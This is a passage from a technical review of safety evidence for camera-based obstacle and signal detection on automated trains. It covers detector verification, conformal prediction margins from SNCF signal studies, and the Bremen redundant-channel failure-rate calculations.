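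Such a proof would cover scenes that nobody photographed, but only those the generator can produce. Someone would have to show that these include what a train's camera will record, which is the original specification problem again. The generated images in the competition are also at most 64 pixels wide.

### Proofs about boxes

A classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a detector can produce thousands of boxes, many of them for the same object. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the usual way to remove duplicates, non-maximum suppression. This procedure keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

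Developers commonly count an object as found if the IoU between the reported box and the correct one is at least 0.5. For distant people, this rule can reject a box that is only slightly misplaced. At 800 m, a person is about five pixels wide in the camera image described earlier. A box of the right size that is one pixel too far left has an IoU of 4/6, or 0.67. If it is two pixels off, the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43, and the detection counts as a miss, although the error on the ground is only about 20 cm. A train needs a different property, for example that at least one box with a sufficient score is close enough to the person for the next module to assign them to the correct track.

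The competition's detector problems leave out the clean-up step, non-maximum suppression. The reduced YOLO network produces 845 boxes per picture, and the property applies to these raw boxes. This is a reasonable shortcut when checking for missed people, because non-maximum suppression deletes a box only when it keeps an overlapping box with a higher score. If a raw box marks a person, some box will remain nearby. However, the remaining box may be far enough to one side that the system places the person next to the track.

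Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA calculate guaranteed limits for the IoU itself in *Verification for Object Detection* (2024). Bounding the intersection and union separately is too pessimistic. Suppose the correct box runs from 0 to 5 pixels, and a verifier has shown that each edge of the predicted box is at most half a pixel off. The smallest possible intersection is 4 pixels and the largest possible union is 6, which gives a lower limit of 0.67. But no single box produces both, and the true minimum is 0.8. Cohen and colleagues' method outperformed a simpler version of interval bounds on images of runways and handwritten digits.

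Lébé and colleagues mention another verified detector, a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in crops of 128 by 128 pixels. They conclude that formal methods do not yet work for large detectors and datasets. Runways are also an easier subject than people on a railway, because an image usually contains one runway and its shape hardly varies. Randomized smoothing also works for detectors if the system takes the median box, but one such method needs 2,000 network runs per image.

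As a compromise, Lébé and colleagues built LipSSD, a version of the standard detector SSD whose layers limit how much a change in the image can affect the output. They then attacked both LipSSD and the ordinary SSD with image changes designed to make the detectors miss objects. The scores below account for both missed objects and false alarms, and 100 is the best possible score.

| Pictures | Ordinary SSD | Ordinary SSD under attack | LipSSD | LipSSD under attack |
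|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road scenes | 79.8 | 32.7 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| Runways | 95.1 | 16.0 | 94.8 | 47.7 |
| Everyday photographs | 78.7 | 2.2 | 56.6 | 37.4 |

The attack on the road scenes was so small that, spread evenly over the picture, it would change each colour value by about a seventh of one brightness level. The ordinary detector still lost more than half its score, while LipSSD lost about one point. On everyday photographs, where the attack was stronger and there were 20 types of object, LipSSD's robustness lowered its score on unattacked images by 22 points. LipSSD took about twice as long to train, but running it takes no extra computation.

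LipSSD offers railways a sturdier detector but does not yet come with a certificate. The part that positions the boxes has no limit on its sensitivity, because researchers do not yet know how well networks with such a limit can estimate positions. The paper also contains no railway images.

### Pretrained models

Railway images are scarce, so developers often adapt a model that has already been trained on a huge general dataset. The supplier rarely publishes the whole dataset. A train builder can therefore check whether its own railway images cover every operating condition, but it cannot do the same for the data that shaped most of the model's parameters. For a fair test, the builder also needs unpublished images, because the original dataset may have included public railway datasets.

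Updates are easier to control, provided the builder keeps its own frozen copy of the parameters. But if the supplier later corrects a fault, the builder must either keep the fault or switch to the new version and repeat the adaptation and testing. A model that runs on the supplier's servers could change without the builder's knowledge, so it cannot be used for a safety function.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, depend most heavily on such data. In *CogRail*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 6 to 11 billion parameters on railway scenes. They assembled 842 pictures with 2,150 marked objects from two public datasets, and pasted animals, people, vehicles and stones into some pictures that had too few. For each object, the model chose one of three answers about its position, its movement and the threat it posed.

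Without adaptation, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL, averaged 48% and the worst 30%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The most important errors concerned serious threats, such as an obstacle on the track. On pictures from one dataset, the models recognised between 0 and 44% of these threats. These percentages are consistent with a test containing only about 25 serious threats, of which the best model would have found 11. The researchers had already drawn a box around every object, so the models made these errors without having to find the objects themselves.

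After Tian and colleagues trained the models on all three questions together, the models recognised 67 to 100% of serious threats on the same dataset. Judging by the percentages, the test objects seem to have differed from those used before, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The 100% result is also misleading because it came from Yi-VL, which rated none of the safe objects as safe. About three quarters of its warnings of serious threats were wrong, so a train that braked for each one would often stop unnecessarily.

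Some answers did not name any of the three options, so the researchers counted each as the option with the most similar wording. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a train would need a defined reaction to an answer it cannot interpret. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score much higher, but the builder would still not know what the training data contained.

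### Computers on the train

A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB of memory to store them at two bytes each, and it has to produce its output while the train still has room to brake. The computer running the model must also detect its own faults. Railway safety computers commonly do this by running the same calculation on two processors and switching to a safe state if the results differ.

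Rounding differences between graphics processors complicate this comparison. If a person's score is very close to the threshold, one processor may report the person and the other may not. The designers must allow small differences without hiding real faults. The organisers of the verification competition met a similar problem, so they fixed the software version and processor type for checking counterexamples, and put results that satisfy the condition only to within 0.0001 in a separate category. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that other software or hardware could still reverse a borderline verdict.

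On-board chips often calculate with whole numbers to save time and energy. The NNV verifier can account for rounding in stored weights, but Tumlin and colleagues state that it does not yet model whole-number arithmetic during the calculation. Engineers could compensate by proving that the score stays above the threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error, but this makes each proof harder.

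### Ways to use a large model without verifying all of it

Engineers can train a small network to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation, and verify only the small network. Distillation could also help with LipSSD, whose special layers cannot reuse a pretrained model's parameters but could be trained on its outputs. The small network will usually be less accurate, especially if it has to be small enough for branch and bound, and it will copy some of the large model's mistakes.

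Another option is to verify only the last layers. The early layers then serve as a fixed function that turns an image into a short list of numbers, called features. In a text example from the competition, a large language model turns each sentence into features, and a small network with 128 hidden units sorts them into two classes. The contributors rephrased each sentence in many ways and computed the smallest box containing the resulting features. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the small network gives the right class everywhere in the box.

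A railway could do the same with many pictures of a person between the rails. The proof would be fast, but it would not cover the part of the network where most errors arise. A new picture of a person may produce features outside the box, and a small change in the pixels may change the features a lot. An on-board check could detect when the features fall outside the box, but not when a picture of an empty track produces features inside it.

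Developers can also use the large model off the train to help label training images. *FMG-Det* (2025) uses SAM, a pretrained model that outlines objects, to correct badly drawn bounding boxes. SAM usually outlines objects well, but it sometimes captures only part of an object or includes background. The method therefore keeps the original box whenever the correction would move it too far. People still have to check a sample of the labels, because the network on the train will learn any systematic error in them.

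A large model used on the train as a second check on the main detector is safest if it can only add warnings. It then cannot cause the train to miss a person the main detector has found, although each false warning may stop the train. If it can also cancel the main detector's warnings, its misses become dangerous and it needs the same safety evidence as the main detector.

Finally, engineers can leave the network unverified and add a simpler, verifiable checker for its output. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* takes this approach with a network that detects railway signals. In simulation, the checker removed every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones. A checker that examines only the bounding boxes the network reports cannot find a person the network missed.

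## Railway signals at SNCF: error margins with a statistical guarantee

A supplier that cannot prove anything about a large detector can still measure the usual error in its bounding boxes and allow for it. Researchers from the French railway SNCF and several partners tried this in two 2023 studies on detecting railway signals in pictures taken from the driver's position. Without using the detector's internal workings, they enlarged every box it reported by a margin chosen so that the enlarged box would contain the whole signal at least 90% of the time. This guarantee covers new pictures, but only on average, whereas a robustness proof covers every small change to one known picture.

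### The pictures and the detectors

On French high-speed lines, signals appear on a display in the cab. Equipping the whole network this way would cost too much, so drivers on secondary lines still read lamps beside the track. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a camera system to help these drivers. One step would draw a box around the signal in the image, and a later step would read the signal from the part inside the box. A box that cuts off a lamp could lead to a wrong reading.

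IRT SystemX's *FRSign*, an earlier dataset made with SNCF, Alstom and the engineering firm Systra, had more than 100,000 pictures of French signals. But the statistical method requires independent pictures, which successive video frames are not. The researchers instead took frames from cab videos on YouTube, with the uploader's permission, spacing them at least a few seconds apart, and marked every visible signal by hand. The first study used 1,395 pictures from 25 lines. The second, Andéol, Fel and colleagues' *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), used 3,414 pictures from 41 lines, showing 3,508 signals in total.

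The dataset contains only frames in which a ready-made detector, run with a low threshold, detected something. A signal that this detector missed could enter the dataset only if the detector found something else in the same frame. The dataset therefore probably contains too few of the hardest signals, so error rates measured on it may be too low.

The researchers compared YOLOv5, the transformer DETR, and DiffusionDet, which starts from random boxes and gradually refines them. All three had been trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers used their "traffic light" category to detect railway signals. They scored the detectors by average precision, which accounts for misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. In the first study, with a lenient overlap requirement (an IoU of 0.3), DiffusionDet scored 0.84, DETR 0.53 and two versions of YOLOv5 0.24 and 0.29. When the IoU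 had to reach 0.8, even DiffusionDet scored only 0.33. It found most signals but outlined them imprecisely, and adding a margin can correct that kind of error.

### How conformal prediction sets the margin

The method, called conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Hold back some marked pictures that played no part in training. These are the calibration pictures.
2. Run the detector on them and pair each true box with a predicted box that overlaps it.
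3. Measure how far each predicted box falls short. If the true box extends 3 pixels further to the left, 1 further to the right and 5 further up, and ends 2 pixels earlier at the bottom, a margin of 5 pixels would have been enough. The error for this box is 5.
4. Sort the n errors and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where α is the accepted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Move every side of each new box outwards by that amount.

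With 99 calibration boxes and α = 10%, the rule gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest error becomes the margin. If that error is 7 pixels, every new box grows by 7 pixels on each side.

This works because, if a new picture comes from the same source as the others, the error of its box is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 known errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the margin is large enough. This holds for any detector, good or bad, as long as the pictures are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have arrived in any other order.

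Strict targets require many boxes. With 99 boxes, the lowest possible α is 1%, and the margin at that level is the largest error among the 99. A failure rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 boxes.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. The true success rate of any one margin varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for a set of 99 boxes and about 1 point for a set of 1,000.

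### How much the boxes grew

The first study set a separate margin for each side and divided the 10% failure rate equally among the four. This is more cautious than using the largest shortfall. With 99 boxes, each side's margin would be its 98th smallest error. The researchers tried margins in pixels and margins proportional to the size of the box. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2024) give the full results for DiffusionDet in the journal version.

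| Boxes | Detected signals entirely inside their box | Average area compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.6% | 1 |
| Enlarged by about 5 to 7 pixels per side | 92.1% | 2.9 times |
| Enlarged by 21 to 37% of the box's width or height per side | 89.4% | 2.3 times |

The 10.6% is better than it looks, because only one box in 16, or 6%, would contain the whole signal if each side were equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the true edge.

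Such margins would be too large for distant obstacles. The pixel margins add about 12 pixels to the width of a box. In images from the camera described earlier, a person 800 m away is five pixels wide, so the enlarged box would be 17 pixels wide, or about 1.7 m on the ground. That is wider than the track, so the train might brake for someone standing safely beside it.

The first study's guarantee also applies only to signals the detector found. If a detector finds half of all signals and 90% of its enlarged boxes contain the whole signal, the system has correctly boxed only 45% of all signals. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the method as a complement to careful training rather than a substitute for it.

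### Conformal risk control: counting whole pictures

The second study extended the guarantee to whole pictures with conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It bounds an average loss instead of the chance of a failure. The loss L for a picture is a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of its signals that are not entirely inside the enlarged boxes. The rule chooses the smallest margin λ for which

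(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new picture. With 99 pictures and α = 10%, the losses may total at most 9. A picture with one of its two signals uncovered adds 0.5 to this total.

If the detector reports nothing in a picture that contains a signal, the loss is now 1 whatever the margin, because there is no box to enlarge. The table compares this approach with a margin based only on detected signals. Growth refers to the sides of the box, so a value of 3 means about nine times the area. The targets in the last two columns are averages over pictures.

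| Detector | Average precision | Growth, detected signals only | Growth, 90% of signals fully covered | Growth, 90% of signal area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, as supplied | 0.23 | 1.35 | impossible | impossible |
| DETR, as supplied | 0.29 | 1.81 | impossible | impossible |
| DiffusionDet, as supplied | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5, retrained on signals | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
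| DETR, retrained on signals | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

YOLOv5 ranks best when only detected signals count, because it reports few boxes and places them well, but it ranks worst when missed signals count too. For two detectors, no margin could meet the target because too many pictures had no usable box. The other detectors came close to the target on the test pictures, with average losses of 9 to 12%.

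An older and stricter criterion required the predicted boxes to fully cover at least 75% of the signals in 90% of pictures. Meeting it made the sides of DiffusionDet's boxes almost ten times longer. Andéol and colleagues consider boxes that large unusable and suggest that covering most of a signal may be enough in practice.

The whole-picture guarantee also has two weaknesses. First, it counts a signal as covered if any box covers it, including one that the detector drew around something else. A box with sides 13 times longer may well cover a missed signal by accident, without the detector having recognised it. Second, pictures without signals have a loss of zero, which lowers the average. If a third of the pictures had no signals, an average loss of 10% would allow an average of 15% on the rest.

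The signal counts are also odd. For the detectors used as supplied, the study reports 1,974 signals in 1,500 test pictures, which leaves 1,534 for the 1,914 calibration pictures. That is 1.3 signals per test picture and 0.8 per calibration picture. A random split would almost never produce such a gap, so either a figure is wrong or the two sets were not exchangeable.

### Average guarantees and single scenes

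Suppose 5% of the calibration pictures show fog. If the enlarged boxes cover 94% of signals in clear weather and only 14% in fog, the average is still 90% and the guarantee holds, although it would be of almost no benefit to a driver in fog.

A guarantee for each individual scene would be far more useful, but Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that it is impossible without further assumptions. The calibration set contains no second copy of the scene in front of the train, so the method has to use errors from other scenes, and without such assumptions those errors need not resemble the errors in this one.

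The guarantee may not hold on a new line, because the pictures do not come from the same source as the calibration set. Different signal posts, different vegetation or a slightly higher camera could be enough to invalidate it. The guarantee may also fail within a single journey, where many pictures show the same signal. A signal in view for ten seconds appears in 100 pictures if the camera takes ten a second. A 10% failure rate could then mean ten bad pictures of every signal, which is harmless if the system combines all the pictures of each signal, or it could mean that all 100 pictures are bad for one signal in ten.

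The researchers concede most of this. In the second study, they write that the assumptions will have to change for continuous streams of data and that conformal prediction alone is unlikely to bring risk low enough. They call for larger datasets, better detectors and methods designed for the task. Their 10% failure rate was for demonstration, and it is ten times the 1% target in safe.trAIn even before allowing for unfamiliar scenes.

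### Later work on missed objects

The 2023 studies kept the detector's confidence threshold fixed at 0.3 in the whole-picture experiments. The 2025 method, SeqCRC, calibrates this threshold first, lowering it until the detector reports enough boxes. It then sets the margin and a list of possible object types for each box. In a test with DETR on everyday photographs, the target was a box shortfall of at most 2%, and the measured shortfall was 1.8%. The system kept about 19 boxes per picture to achieve this.

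The first step only counts boxes, so if a picture shows one person and the detector reports one bush, the count is correct. The margin in the next step then has to make up for the wrong position. The method also sets no limit on false alarms, as Andéol and colleagues state. Andéol and Masséna (2025) have since applied the method to railway signals in *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*.

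Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) reran SeqCRC in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* and found that SeqCRC's software misplaces YOLOv8's boxes when it processes several pictures together. In a small test, this fault increased the growth in box sides from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54. The published results probably contain the same fault, yet their overall error rate met its target. This is expected, because the method widens the margins until they compensate for a bad detector. An assessor who checked only the coverage would not notice the fault, so the safety case should also include the size of the margins.

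An exact box may not be necessary for deciding whether to brake. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a simpler guarantee that limits how often a camera system fails to raise an alarm when a picture shows fire or smoke. A railway version would limit how often the system reports a clear track when something is on it, which is much closer to the false negative in the safety target. This limit would still be an average over pictures like those in the calibration set.

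### Changing weather and video

An obvious way to handle fog is to calibrate separately for each kind of weather. Taylor and colleagues tested this on road pictures, with a limit of 20% missed objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept misses at about 19% in fog, rain, snow and sand, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per picture. On another dataset, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night when the threshold was set on clear days. Night thresholds reduced this to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. At ten pictures a second, even 1.6 false alarms per picture means 16 a second, so a train could not brake for each one.

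The detector produced no box for between 11 and 18% of the objects, even at the lowest threshold, and calibration cannot recover them. The system also needs information about the current weather, and the team's attempts to recognise fog from the camera alone failed.

Another approach is to weight the calibration pictures, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. If fog makes up 5% of the calibration pictures but 20% of those on a new line, each fog picture gets a weight of 4 and every other picture about 0.84. This works only if the railway knows the new proportions and fog looks the same on both lines. When conditions drift, the railway can give recent pictures more weight, but someone has to keep marking the true boxes in them.

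If the proportions are unknown, the margin can be set for the worst group. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the standard method fell below its target in some mixtures of 26 data domains. The paper's three proposed methods met the target in every mixture, as did a worst-case version, which was far too cautious. All of these methods still need calibration data from every group the train will meet.

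For video, a guarantee must cover the train's whole approach to an obstacle rather than separate images. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) applies conformal methods to finding the moment in a video that matches a description, a different task from following a signal or a person over successive frames. Each complete approach could serve as one calibration example, with a loss of 1 if the system does not report the obstacle before the train reaches braking distance. The rule for conformal risk control would then apply unchanged, but with 99 calibration approaches, a 1% limit would allow no failures.

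## The Bremen freight train study: combining unreliable detectors into a reliable one

Detectors that each miss 4% of obstacles could still be useful together if they almost never missed the same one. Gleirscher and colleagues, at the University of Bremen and the Technical University of Denmark, applied this idea to a GoA4 freight train on open track. They concluded that six camera channels, each missing 4% of obstacles, can together meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour at up to 120 km/h, without lidar or radar. The calculation is sound only if the channels fail independently, and the researchers had no railway data to show that they do.

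### Six channels and two kinds of voter

The system consists of three identical-looking modules with two channels each. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring, and runs a program that searches the image for obstacles. In each module, one channel uses a neural network. The other preferably uses conventional image processing with hand-written rules, but it may use a differently trained network instead.

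A simple component called a voter compares the outputs of the module's two channels. It reports an obstacle if either channel does, and if their distance estimates differ, it passes on the shorter one. If the channels contradict each other for a long time, it reports a fault. Unless the hardware fails, a module therefore misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it.

Another voter compares the three modules and brakes the train as soon as they disagree. An obstacle then goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it. Engineers call this a three-out-of-three system because all three modules must report a clear track before the train may continue.

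### The fault tree

The risk assessment has five steps and begins with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to its possible causes. The event here is a false negative from one module. It can occur if the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement, or if both channels fail at once because of their cameras or detection programs.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that engineers develop the voters, the wiring and the program that runs the network to SIL 4, and that no design mistakes remain in them. The remaining risk comes from hardware faults and from detection programs failing to recognise obstacles. They later calculate that hardware faults contribute almost nothing, so nearly all the risk comes from failed recognition.

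### Testing for kinds of image that nobody has found

In the second step, testers estimate how often each channel misses an obstacle. The obvious way is to show it many pictures of obstacles and count the misses. In a follow-up report from Bremen, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) calculated that testers need 367,702 independent pictures to measure a miss rate of about 4% to within 0.1 percentage points with 99.9% confidence.

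The Bremen team objects to this method because pictures that look varied to people may all exercise the same small part of the network. The team therefore sorts images by how the network processes them. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output. Pictures of two cars might share a class, while a picture of a cow belongs to another because every gradual change from car to cow passes through images that the network classifies as clear track. For the conventional channel, a class contains the images that take the same path through the program.

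Testers then draw random pictures until they have seen every known class. The number of pictures this takes is the answer to an old puzzle, the coupon collector's problem: how many packets of cereal must a child open to collect every card in a series? If the classes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected number is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−pₙx))] dx

For ten equally common classes, this gives about 29 pictures.

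The danger is an undiscovered class full of obstacles that the network misses. Gleirscher and colleagues add such a class to the formula with an assumed probability u. If u is one in 1,000, the expected number of pictures rises from 29 to about 1,000. If testers draw many more than that and the class never appears, they can conclude that it is rarer than assumed, or absent.

However, the formula does not reduce the number of pictures needed. The other classes do not affect the chance of finding the hidden one, so testers still need about 3/u pictures for 95% confidence, as in any test without a failure. Peleska and colleagues later called the coupon collector solution "of lesser importance" and replaced it with simulation. They also add the estimated probability of undiscovered classes to the miss rate, on the cautious assumption that the network misses every obstacle in them. The image classes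 are the more useful part of the method because they let testers measure how much of the network's behaviour they have covered, which ordinary code coverage cannot do.

An invented example in the follow-up report assumes ten types of obstacle, with at most two of them on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacle and three classes of false alarm, so there are 330 classes of error. If the network misses obstacles in 2% of pictures and raises false alarms in another 2%, each class accounts for about one picture in 8,250. By the coupon collector formula, testers would need about 53,000 pictures on average to see all 330 classes at least once, and the method requires several such batches.

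The team knew of no public collection of railway obstacle pictures, so they tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Sorting the 60,000 training images into classes took about four and a half hours of processor time. The network reported no obstacle in 6 training images that contained one, or 0.01% (the report incorrectly gives 0.1%). It made the same error on 52 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.52%.

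Even this figure probably understates the miss rate. The image counts suggest that the digits 0, 1 and 2 stood for obstacles and the other digits for a clear track. Only 3,147 of the test images show one of those three digits, so the network would have missed about 1.7% of the obstacles. Peleska and colleagues concluded that the network was suitable for a freight train's sensor system. The experiment shows that a computer can find the classes for a small network, but it doesn't show how well a network would detect people or fallen trees on a railway track.

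### Testing whether two channels look at the same things

The third step is meant to show that a module's two channels err independently. Haxthausen and colleagues assumed this in their 2022 report because one channel follows rules that people wrote and the other follows weights from training. The 2023 paper adds a test for independence.

The argument for the hardware is that the channels share no camera, board, cable or power supply. Weather can still affect both cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the cameras to detect this themselves, because fog produces a series of identical images without shapes and driving snow looks like random noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, which stops the train.

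For the detection programs, the team uses an explanation method by Sun and colleagues that marks the pixels a program needed for its answer. Testers give both channels the same pictures, record the marked pixels, and apply a chi-squared test, a standard check of whether two quantities vary together. If the test finds a connection, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Peleska and colleagues hope to find that one channel recognises a vehicle by its wheels and the other recognises the same vehicle by its radiator grille.

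With enough pictures, the chi-squared test should find a connection between any two detectors that work, because both mark pixels on the obstacle. When a car stands on the left of the picture, for example, both sets of marks are on the left. Developers could still pass the test by using too few pictures, since failing to find a connection does not prove that there is none.

Passing the test would also provide little evidence about misses, because the marked pixels explain why a channel recognised a vehicle, and the safety calculation depends on the cases where it did not. A channel that relies on the wheels and one that relies on the grille can both miss a vehicle at dusk, when both features are hard to see.

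### The arithmetic

In the fourth step, the researchers build a Markov model of one module. Such a model lists the states that a system can be in, for example "both channels have an image" or "the voter has answered", and how quickly the system moves from each state to the next. A program follows every possible sequence and adds up the probabilities of those that end in a false report of a clear track. The channels' miss rates remain variables, so a railway can insert measured values later. With hardware faults as rare as the researchers assume, the result is close to the product of the two miss rates:

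0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

A module thus misses one obstacle in 625. The researchers assume two demands a day, where a demand is either an obstacle or an image that fog or dirt has spoiled. The fifth step combines three modules:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

| System | Obstacles missed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 25 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 1 in 625 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
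| Two modules that must agree | 1 in 390,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules that must agree | 1 in 244 million | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The 2023 paper gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, about half the value calculated from its inputs. Peleska and colleagues correct this to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The lower figure may come from the Markov model. If half of the simulated demands are spoiled images, and the cameras nearly always detect these, the module misses only 0.08% of all demands, which gives a rate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion about three modules.

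That conclusion would still hold with less accurate channels, as long as they are independent. If each channel missed 10% of obstacles, the system would fail 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour and still meet the target. This margin matters because the 4% comes from work on image classification in general, not from measuring how often a camera on a train misses a person at braking distance. If every channel missed 15%, about the share of objects for which Taylor and colleagues' road detector produced no box, the rate would be 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, nearly ten times the limit.

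### If the modules share a few of their misses

Suppose that one in every hundred obstacles that a module misses is so hard to see that the other two modules miss it as well. The rate of shared failures is then

(2/24) × 0.0016 × 0.01 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is 13 times the limit and about 4,000 times the rate for independent modules. To meet 10⁻⁷, the shared fraction must stay below about one in 1,300. Hardware engineers call this problem common-cause failure. For a pair of redundant sensors, IEC 61508 guidance gives shared fractions between 1 and 10%, and those figures are for hardware faults, which are easier to keep independent than recognition errors.

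Many kinds of obstacle could be missed by several detectors at once. A person in dark clothes at night, a grey rock on grey ballast or a child half hidden by a signal post is hard to see in any camera image. Six cameras like the one described earlier would each show a person 800 m away as the same five pixels, so the extra images would add little information.

The channels need not even resemble each other for this to happen. Suppose that 1% of obstacles appear in conditions so poor that each channel misses half of them, and that each channel misses about 3.5% of the rest. The average is still 4%. Suppose also that within each group the channels fail independently, as if each tossed its own coin. All six then miss an obstacle in the difficult group one time in 64, and the system fails at a rate of

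(2/24) × 0.01 × (1/64) = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is 130 times the limit, even with no similarity between the programs. The channels are connected only because some scenes are harder than others for all of them.

Experiments with software and neural networks suggest that shared errors are normal. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) compared 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that image recognition networks with quite different structures tended to fail on the same pictures, while the errors of people and networks coincided little more often than by chance.

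If this carries over to trains, retraining a network on other pictures or rearranging its layers will not make it independent enough, and the team is right to prefer a channel that works differently. Conventional image processing will probably miss more than 4% of people, but an independent channel can be quite poor and still help. If the three conventional channels each missed 20% of obstacles and the three networks each missed 4%, with all six independent, the rate would be 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, which still meets the target. A channel with another kind of sensor, such as lidar or a thermal camera, is more promising because darkness affects it differently. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend adding radar and lidar to lower the hazard rate further.

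Testers could also check independence directly by counting how often all three modules miss the same obstacle. At two demands a day, the target allows one shared miss in about 830,000 demands. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million separate encounters with obstacles and no shared miss. That is far beyond any test programme, but a much smaller one could still show that the independence assumption is wrong. In 30,000 encounters, a module that misses 0.16% of obstacles would miss about 48. If both other modules also missed one or two of these, the shared fraction would probably be far too high.

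### How often the system has to work

Assuming two demands a day makes the target harder to meet. This rate is probably much higher than the rate at which trains encounter dangerous obstacles, partly because it includes spoiled images. The next table keeps the 4% miss rate and changes only the time between demands.

| Average time between demands | One module, failures per hour | Three modules with 1% of misses shared | Largest shared fraction that meets 10⁻⁷ |
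|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1,000 hours | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 16 |
| 100,000 hours | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | no limit |

If demands came every 1,000 hours, the system could tolerate a shared fraction of 6%, which is much more plausible than one in 1,300. If they came every 100,000 hours, a single module would be enough. The case for the Bremen design therefore depends as much on records of obstacles as on the independence of the channels. A railway that knew its demand rate could decide how many modules to buy.

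A lower demand rate does not make the other doubtful input, the miss rate, any more certain. The model treats each demand as a single processing cycle, in which a channel either recognises the obstacle or does not. On a real approach, each camera takes hundreds of pictures. The channels will recognise some obstacles they missed at first as the train gets closer, but by then it may be too late to stop.

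### The price of stopping at every disagreement

Every rule that makes the system safer also makes it stop more often. Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so independent false alarms add up, while the probabilities of independent misses multiply and a combined miss very quickly becomes rare.

At ten pictures a second, a false alarm rate of one per million pictures would stop a train with a single detector about every 28 hours, and a train with six independent channels about every four and a half hours. In the team's invented example, the rate is 2% of pictures, so at least one of the six channels would raise a false alarm in 11% of processing cycles, or about once a second.

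In practice, the voters would have to wait to see whether an alarm persists before acting on it. The voter within each module already does this before it reports a fault, but Gleirscher and colleagues want the train to brake as soon as the three modules disagree. At 120 km/h, a three-second delay leaves the train 100 m less in which to brake, and the calculation does not include this delay.

Peleska and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the train follows the majority of the three modules. One module's false alarm would then no longer stop it. However, an obstacle would go unnoticed whenever two modules missed it, and there are three possible pairs. With the same 4% channels, the rate would be

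(2/24) × 3 × 0.0016² = 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is six times the limit, so the team would use majority voting only after improving the channels. By the same formula, each channel could miss at most about 2.5%, again assuming the channels are completely independent.

Bad weather causes another kind of stop. Haxthausen and colleagues intend the train to run in all weathers, by day and night, but their design calls for an emergency stop when fog blocks the cameras' view. Someone then takes over by remote control, or a driver boards the train. A freight train stopped on an open line blocks the trains behind it, and fog across a region would stop all the trains there that use the same cameras at once.

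### The route through UL 4600

The team also identified a legal obstacle in EN 50129, the European signalling standard, which accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults only. If two identical relays wear out at unrelated times, engineers may multiply their failure probabilities. But a network that has never learned to recognise a fallen tree has a design fault, and the standard does not let a supplier reduce such a fault by adding channels. The standard therefore does not recognise the study's central calculation.

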